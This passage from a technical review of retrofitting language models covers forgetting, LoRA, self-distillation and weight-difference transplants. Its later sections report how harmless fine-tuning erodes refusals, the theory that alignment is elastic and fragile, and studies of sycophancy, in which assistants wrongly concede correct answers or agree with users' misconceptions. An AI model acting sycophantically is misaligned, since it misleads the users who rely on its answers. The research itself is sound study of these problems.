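The standard recipe for continued pretraining comes from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, who in 2024 raised the learning rate, lowered it again, and mixed some of the old data into the new, which is called replay. For a 405-million-parameter model, 5% replay was enough when moving from one English collection to another, and they used 25% when moving to German. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on the old and new data together. The English result also held at 10 billion parameters.

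Palit and colleagues later varied the learning rate in their biography experiment. Recall of the old facts collapsed further at higher rates, which agrees with the older work, but part of the extra drop reversed once the model had learned the new facts. Testing a model early in continued training can therefore make a high learning rate look worse than it is.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, replay preserved accuracy on the old questions far better than any method that used no old data. The table shows this accuracy for models that answered at least 99% of the new questions correctly.

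| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the new questions | 11.2% |
| Penalising changes to weights judged important | 13.5% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% |
| Freezing the lower layers and the token embeddings | 44.2% |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6% |

Freezing worked fairly well because the early steps undid the question-answering skill mainly in the lower layers. It was less reliable on real tasks. Freezing three layers raised the final score on a sequence of eight instruction-tuning tasks from 47.4 to 53.2. But in a fact-editing test, freezing the same layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%, presumably because the model needed those layers to learn.

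Pure replay requires the original training data, which the makers of some models, such as Llama 3, haven't released. *Memory retaining finetuning via distillation* replaces the data with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In mathematics and code, training with this penalty improved the target skill without sacrificing other capabilities. Teaching a base model to follow instructions, however, involved a trade-off between following instructions and keeping pretraining knowledge.

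The model can also write the replay data itself. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) had the trained model answer 5% of a set of safety prompts and mixed the answers into fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. This helped prevent forgetting.

### Smaller and sparser updates

A developer can also limit the update itself, as LoRA does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. With LoRA, the model kept more of its old abilities than when all the weights were trained, but it usually learned less of the new material.

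Two studies in 2025 each challenged one half of that finding. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA learns as well as full training on datasets of the size typical for post-training, if it is applied to all layers with a suitable learning rate. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found very significant forgetting with standard LoRA in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding a small KL penalty and replaying text similar to the original training data cut the forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task just as well. A penalty ten times stronger removed nearly all the forgetting but slowed learning a little.

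Palit and colleagues' result suggests why a low rank may not protect a model. The shift that hid the old facts was concentrated in a single direction of each weight update, and even a rank-one LoRA can make a change in one direction. LoRA probably helps mostly when it keeps the model's outputs from changing much, which a moderate learning rate can also do.

A sparse update addresses the problem of shared weights more directly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a memory layer, in which each token uses only a few slots. They trained only the slots that the new text used heavily and ordinary pretraining text rarely used. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full training.

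That is a large difference, but the method needs a model that already has a memory layer, and most open models don't have one. Kim and colleagues' MIDUS adds memory layers to a finished model, but nobody has trained the new layers' slots on the original data, so the old knowledge stays in the ordinary weights. The method also suits separate facts better than a skill such as writing proofs, which probably can't fit into a few slots.

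### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

SFT trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which is called on-policy training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared dozens of versions of each method by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use (turning a request into the right software call). The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and there was no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept their scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while the SFT models' scores fell considerably, most of all in mathematics.

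The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

It is convenient that this needs no prompts from the old tasks, since a general model has too many of them to test.

An example with two outcomes shows what the number captures. Suppose the original model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by drawing up a table 10% of the time, and both methods give the right answer. A reward for right answers gives the model no reason to change this split. If all the SFT examples use tables, training might reverse it, and then

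$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

Accuracy hasn't changed, so none of the divergence is necessary. If the share of algebra falls to 1%, the divergence rises to 3.82, and it grows without limit as algebra disappears. Swapping the two models in the formula would cap it at 2.30. The direction used here is therefore very sensitive to a model no longer doing things it used to do. Some divergence is unavoidable when a model learns. For example, raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 90% produces a divergence of at least 1.03.

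Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more strictly on a small image network. When shown a handwritten digit, the network could answer with any digit of the same parity, so there were many equally correct ways to respond. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. A single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%. They also calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original network's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Low divergence therefore seems to matter, and reinforcement learning is one way to get it.

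Penalising wrong answers does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without any penalty, preserved them about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The first result is useful in practice because sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and training on them is simpler than most reinforcement learning.

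A proof for a simplified setting also shows that reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the starting model. The proof swaps the two models when measuring closeness, so it doesn't quite explain the empirical result. But in the image experiment the swapped measure predicted forgetting nearly as well (93%), so the mismatch may not matter much.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. A curve explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models diverged more and forgot less. The divergence estimates came from only 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the gap.

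*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original function of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's attention heads than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly. On-policy training alone may not prevent forgetting. In experiments with robot-control models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports very little forgetting when on-policy reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large pretrained model were used together, but catastrophic forgetting returned when any one of the three was removed.

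### Self-distillation from examples

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks come only with example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from such examples. They use one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the question together with an expert's answer.
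3. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher is useful because a model often performs a task much better after seeing an example. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% with the expert's answer in the prompt. The researchers read 50 of its worked answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't just copying the expert's answer. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT on the same examples did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

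The table shows results for three separate training tasks. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. The average covers the three benchmarks shown and three others.

| Training | New task | MMLU | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.7 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| SFT, science | 32.1 → 66.2 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| Self-distillation, science | 32.1 → 70.2 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
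| SFT, tool use | 42.9 → 63.2 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Self-distillation, tool use | 42.9 → 70.6 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| SFT, medicine | 30.1 → 35.5 | 70.5 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Self-distillation, medicine | 30.1 → 40.2 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 65.4 |

In all three cases, the model learned more and forgot less with self-distillation than with SFT. When the researchers trained one model on the three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills under self-distillation but lost them under SFT. After training on articles about natural disasters of 2025, the self-distilled model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

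Both the teacher and the on-policy training contributed. Training the student on answers the teacher had written in advance worked better than ordinary SFT, but not as well as the full method.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theoretical reason why self-distillation causes less forgetting than SFT. They model reasoning as a path through a graph with many routine steps and a few difficult ones. In their model, self-distillation changes the weights only at the difficult steps that the example points out, while SFT changes them at every step and overwrites routine steps that other tasks need. But they assume that tasks conflict only in the routine steps, which self-distillation leaves unchanged, so we can't use the proof to estimate how much real models would forget.

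The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, it was worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Student models sometimes copied the teacher's opening, "Based on the text...", even though they had been given no such text.

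A more important limitation here is that self-distillation works poorly when the new behaviour is very different from the old. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Keeping the teacher close to the original model protects the original's abilities, but it also makes the teacher a poor source of behaviour that the original wouldn't show even after seeing an example.

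Self-distillation can also restore a capability that further training has weakened. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's science score fell from 60.0% to 37.9% after SFT on tool use. Self-distillation with the original model as the teacher raised the score to 61.5%, and the model kept its tool-use skill. However, this step reused the earlier training data, so the model may have relearned the knowledge rather than recovered it.

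### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The longer-trained model was the better base model, but after instruction tuning it scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

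They argue that this happens because longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Even random noise of a fixed size did more damage to later pretraining checkpoints. In the formula above, $H$ grows, so the same update does more harm. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model learns.

This problem differs from the one Liew and Kato found, where a long first stage made later training less productive. Both make retrofits harder, because developers prefer to start from models with as much pretraining as possible. The effect may be smaller in large models, since OLMo-1B had seen well over 2,000 tokens per parameter and few models with tens of billions of parameters come near that ratio. Most of the experiments changed all the weights with SFT, so they don't show whether frozen blocks or on-policy training would avoid the problem.

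### What a retention score can miss

Papers on continued training often claim that a model "retains its general abilities" based on a handful of benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks can decide the result. After SFT on tool use, the model in the table lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 24.5 on IFEval, so a paper that reported only MMLU could reasonably have claimed good retention.

Multiple-choice tests seem to be the least sensitive to lost capabilities. Four of the six benchmarks are usually multiple-choice, and their scores fell by an average of 3.7 points after SFT on tool use, while HumanEval and IFEval, which require written answers, fell by 20. A model can still rank the right option first after becoming much worse at writing long answers, where one bad token affects everything after it.

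An average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, even with the better methods. Self-distillation on science lowered the average by only one point, but the IFEval score fell by 7.5 points, and gains in programming and common sense offset most of that drop in the average. Reporting the largest loss along with the average would take no extra work.

Some damage doesn't appear in these scores. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that came without written reasoning, the model's answers shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, and its medical accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. They noticed the shorter reasoning only because they counted tokens. None of the six benchmarks measures calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. They also don't test how well a model handles long documents, an ability that fine-tuning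 could easily damage because its examples are usually short.

Honesty was tested only in part, with TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell by 8 to 11 points after SFT on each of the three tasks and by less than two after self-distillation. The model answers each question once and its answer is never challenged, so the scores can't show whether it has started giving up correct answers whenever a user objects.

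## Does preference tuning survive a retrofit?

Further training can weaken a chat model's refusals and instruction-following while leaving its knowledge largely intact, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Any retrofit that trains the original weights carries this risk. Much of the loss is easy to repair, either with a few examples or with weights from the original model.

### Refusals after harmless training

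Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instruction data. The main dataset, Alpaca, contained everyday requests with helpful answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. They then gave each model a fixed set of harmful requests and had another model judge whether the answers were unsafe. All figures in the table are percentages.

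| Harmless training | Llama, unsafe answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, unsafe answers | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained versions of each model on 256 or about 10,000 extra refusal examples, and these versions gave no unsafe answers at first. After training on 100 harmless examples, the two Llama versions answered unsafely 85.7% and 59.6% of the time, and a version trained with DPO instead did so 67.0% of the time.

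After 100 examples, Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU, but Llama lost almost 14, and after 5,000 examples Llama scored 28%, when guessing would give 25%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively limited, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Training that does this much damage is a poor guide to the effects of careful fine-tuning.

An experiment with lighter training found much less drift. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained five chat models on each of five narrow tasks, such as writing database queries or summarising conversations. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA and made one pass through the data. With clean data, four of the five models still gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the test questions. The exception was Mistral 7B, which started at 11.7% and ended between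 9.6% and 21.3%, depending on the task.

Refusals therefore seem to depend on many of the same things as the model's other existing abilities, including how many weights the developer trains and for how long. They can disappear even when scores on a benchmark such as MMLU fall only slightly, so a developer has to test for them separately.

### Restoring the refusals

After the runs on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. After the runs on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. General scores mostly held steady during the repair, but two of the eight repaired models lost 10.6 and 13.0 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

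Some of the recovery needed no training. When Guo and colleagues made each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra examples. A fixed phrase adds no knowledge of what is harmful, so the fine-tuned models must still have been able to recognize many harmful requests.

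Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They checked this by reading the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last, which gives a provisional score for every possible next token. In the fine-tuned model, scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the late layers, but scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose further.

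They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its next-token scores directly from that state. Copying it would restore most of the old output wherever the damage had occurred.

Guo and colleagues don't report giving the ten repair examples to a model without safety training, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was new learning. Their general benchmarks consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which wouldn't show whether the repaired model had also started refusing harmless requests.

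Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They measured each model's prediction error on a set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and the two sets of errors had correlations of 0.77 to above 0.99. On general instruction data, the correlations ranged from about −0.06 to 0.51. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all examples equally. If training made every harmful text more probable by the same factor, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had become less safe.

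Their repair results are more convincing. They adjusted the fine-tuned weights to make harmful text less probable while limiting the damage to task performance. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.0% of harmful test prompts unsafely and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.5% unsafely.

A developer who still has the original chat model can also copy some of its weights into the fine-tuned model. Yang, Tao and colleagues choose the weights that bring the fine-tuned model's internal response to harmful prompts closer to the original's, then undo some of the copying if performance on the new task drops. Across 125 fine-tuned models, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered task performance by 2.93%. Most of those models were trained on some harmful examples, so they had more damage to repair than clean data usually causes.

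### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that preference tuning is fragile because tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a token, an efficient code can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a text well is therefore the same as training it to compress the text.

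Ji and colleagues then treat pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$, alignment data $\mathcal{D}_2$ and later fine-tuning data $\mathcal{D}_3$ as one collection that a single model has to compress. A model with limited capacity compresses the whole collection best by giving priority to the largest part. In their formal version, the model's probability for a continuation is an average over the datasets, weighted by size:

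$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\,p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

They derive how the model's fit to the old data changes as the amount of new data grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \qquad l=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, a little new data changes the model's fit to the alignment set roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff and a weak spring joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak one much further.

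The theory predicts that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than to move back (resistance). It also predicts that the further a model has been tuned from its original behaviour, the faster it returns when later training pushes it back (rebound).

The formal result relies on the strong assumption that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the model learns from all of them together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

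The weighted average ignores training order and the chat format, so it can underestimate how often a chat model refuses. Suppose pretraining text follows a certain prompt with a refusal 10% of the time, alignment data always follow it with one, and the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger. The formula gives a refusal probability of $(1000 \times 0.1 + 1)/1001$, or about 10.1%. Real chat models can refuse such prompts almost every time, because the alignment data come last and the chat format indicates which kind of text to continue.

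The derivation also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so it rises when compression improves, but they interpret a rise as a loss. The mathematics therefore gives weaker support to the claim that the model gets worse at alignment data than to the claim that these data are more sensitive to new training.

### What the elasticity experiments tested

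To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and collected answers from three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later answers and later checkpoints on earlier answers. Training on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The two directions used different answers, so some of the gap may arise because one set was easier to predict.

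In the rebound experiments, models were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but they lost that positivity faster and ended up more negative. Simple overwriting wouldn't predict that final difference. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers, and the rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Models trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second also rebounded, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

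All of these rebound tests trained the model on one behaviour and then on its opposite, so they don't show that a model returns to its pretrained behaviour when the new data are neutral, as they would be in most retrofits. Ji and colleagues also didn't follow elasticity through a full course of pretraining and alignment, because of the cost.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this with harmless data. They trained chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, an instruction dataset, selected by the size of the gradient each produced. Training on large-gradient examples reduced safety the most and left the models closest to the pretrained distribution. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.68 after medium-gradient ones.

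Answer length could also explain these results. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers where a chat model would normally write more. Learning to give short answers would make a model less like a chat assistant even if the pretraining data had no influence. The team also checked whether large gradients pointed from the tuned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers.

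Whichever explanation is right, training on medium-gradient examples led to fewer unsafe answers than training on a random selection: 5.8% instead of 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.9% instead of 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It required no safety data.

Elasticity is harder to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' repair. If small alignment sets have so little influence, ten examples shouldn't be able to reverse the effect of a hundred. The models had probably not fully returned to their pretrained behaviour. It is also unclear what elasticity predicts about sycophancy unless one knows how much of it the model learned in pretraining.

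### Converting the base model or the chat model

Converting a finished chat model, as Shapiro did, avoids the post-training that DeepSeek had to run after converting its base model, but only if the chat model's tuning survives. Studies of continued pretraining suggest that some of it won't.

*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news articles. The chat version became worse at following instructions as it trained on more news. Its IFEval score fell from 35.3% to 29.2% after 100 million tokens and to 22.6% after a billion. In the table, the transplanted model is the base version trained on the same billion tokens, with the chat model's tuning restored by adding the difference between the original chat and base weights.

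| Llama 3 8B model | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K, strict format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Chat model trained on the news | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Base model trained on the news, plus transplant | 37.5 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

MMLU rose in the chat model while IFEval fell by more than a third, so a knowledge benchmark again missed the damage.

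The order of training can also affect how much a model learns from new documents. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024), training Llama-2 7B on new documents raised its accuracy on questions about them from 9.5% to 27.2%, and instruction tuning afterwards raised it to 30.3%. The paper argues for instruction tuning before training on the documents. It also mixed 64 question-and-answer pairs into the documents so that the model wouldn't forget how to answer in that format. A developer converting a chat model directly could try mixing in chat data on a larger scale.

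Repeating the post-training is the safest choice for a lab that still has its original data and reward models. Outsiders usually can't repeat it. Meta reports using about 10 million human-annotated examples for the Llama 3 chat models, but it hasn't released them. An outsider who starts from the base model would therefore produce a different assistant, with different refusals and probably different faults.

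### Transplanting the tuning as a difference in weights

The transplant avoids most of this work. The developer subtracts the original base model's weights from the chat model's and adds the difference to the retrained base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{retrained}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the chat model, the difference is 0.03. If further training of the base moves the weight to 0.58, the new value is $0.58 + 0.03 = 0.61$. This takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, with no training. Huang, Li and colleagues (*Chat Vector*, 2023) call the difference a chat vector, while Jindal and colleagues call it an instruction residual.

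It works best if the two changes don't interfere. Let $a$ be the change from post-training and $b$ the change from further training. For any output $f$ of the model, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$,

$$f(\theta+a+b) \approx f(\theta) + g\cdot(a+b) + \tfrac12 a^{T}Ha + \tfrac12 b^{T}Hb + a^{T}Hb$$

The chat model already includes the terms that contain only $a$, and the retrained base includes those that contain only $b$. The last term appears only when someone combines the two changes, so neither training run could correct for it. It grows with the size of both changes, which is a reason to expect transplants to get worse after very long retrofits.

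Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and compared several ways of turning it into an assistant. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. The transplant scored 7.03, the retrained base fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples scored 6.13, and the original chat model given both the Chinese text and the fine-tuning scored 6.46. On toxicity, where lower is better, the transplant scored 0.07, the chat model trained directly on Chinese text 0.11, and the retrained base 0.16.

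Ordinary fine-tuning can still work better than a transplant alone. On Chinese-LLaMA, another model in the same study, fine-tuning scored 7.58, the transplant scored 7.07, and the two together scored 7.86. Jindal and colleagues' transplanted model solved 73.2% of the GSM8K problems but wrote only 49.5% of its answers correctly in the required format. It had kept most of the original chat model's mathematical ability but lost some of its precision in following a format.

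Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They started from the chat model and added part of the change from language training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{retrained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the earlier formula. They set $\gamma$ to 0.7, which keeps the result closer to the chat model. In the example above, the weight would become $0.53 + 0.7 \times 0.08 = 0.586$.

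The adapted models outperformed the original chat models in all three languages on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. In mathematics, they improved in Swahili and Urdu but declined in Galician, and on MMLU questions they declined in Urdu and Galician. Owodunni and Kumar found no clear reason for these declines. They suspect that the tokenizer hurt performance in Urdu by splitting its script into too many pieces, and that simply adding weights also has limits.

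Results on newer models are also mixed. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes transplants onto two Qwen3 models trained on Cantonese text. On a Hong Kong benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 3.18% above the official chat model. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 2.55% below it, with most of the loss on English MMLU questions. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the same method to reasoning. It takes the difference between a model before and after post-training, scales it, and adds it to a Japanese model.

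### When the retrofit changes the shape

Every weight in the formula needs a counterpart in the same place in all three models. The models also need a common ancestor, because the neurons of two separately trained models don't correspond, even if their matrices have the same size. Owodunni and Kumar point out that adding tokens for a new script changes the number of parameters, which hinders this kind of merging.

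Added layers cause a similar problem. In LLaMA Pro, 32 of the 40 blocks come from the base model, but the chat model has no counterpart for the other eight. The simplest solution would be to add the difference to the 32 old blocks and leave the new ones alone. If the old blocks stayed frozen during the retrofit, they still have the base model's weights, so adding the difference turns them into the chat model's blocks. The result is the chat model with the eight trained blocks inserted.

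If the new blocks still output zero, this would reproduce the chat model exactly. Trained blocks, however, are adapted to the base model's residual stream and would now receive the chat model's. How well they would work with it is an open question, since Huang, Jindal, Owodunni and their colleagues all kept the number of layers the same.

Other retrofits would be harder to combine with a transplant. The looped TinyLlama has lost six layers, so the weight difference for those layers cannot be added, and the difference for the looped layers would take effect on every pass. The temporal residual keeps the shape of all the original matrices, but after the retrofit their weights depend on a carried state that the chat model never had. After either transplant, a developer would probably need to train the model further and should test instruction-following and refusals again.

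### Unwanted habits in the same difference

The difference $\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ contains everything that post-training changed, whether or not the developer wanted it. Huang and colleagues' transplanted model declined inappropriate requests in Chinese because the refusals transferred along with the conversational ability. If post-training taught the donor to flatter users or abandon correct answers, those habits can transfer too. None of the benchmarks that Jindal and colleagues or Owodunni and Kumar used measures whether a model gives in when a user objects.

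Adding less of the difference weakens its useful effects along with the flattery. When Huang and colleagues added only half of it to Chinese-LLaMA, the score for answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61. A model they had already fine-tuned in Chinese did about as well with half the difference (7.89) as with all of it (7.86), so a developer with their own instruction data might be able to add less of it. That would reduce the flattery only if the developer's data didn't reintroduce it, and it wouldn't remove any flattery already in the base model.

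## Where do sycophancy and reward-seeking habits come from?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones and that preference tuning strengthens this bias. Some evidence supports both claims. But models also flatter users before any preference tuning, and researchers disagree about how much the tuning adds.

### Do people reward agreement?

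Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also judged an argument or poem more favourably if the user claimed to have written it. They could name the author of a famous poem, but if a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, they often discussed it as Plath's.

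All five assistants had gone through training on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how closely the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

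$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

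In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with answers that agreed with the user's mistake. They chose the agreeing answers from 4,096 attempts for their persuasiveness. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

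Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistake and had no internet access. When they chose the wrong answer, they had probably found it convincing, so this experiment is better evidence that facts are hard to check than that people like flattery.

A preference for agreement is also harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models' answers, and to Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons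 in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The last two columns give the difference between "more" and "less" in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +23.4 |
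| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the preference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. However, Chatbot Arena voters also strongly preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference evidently depends a good deal on who rates the answers and what instructions they receive.

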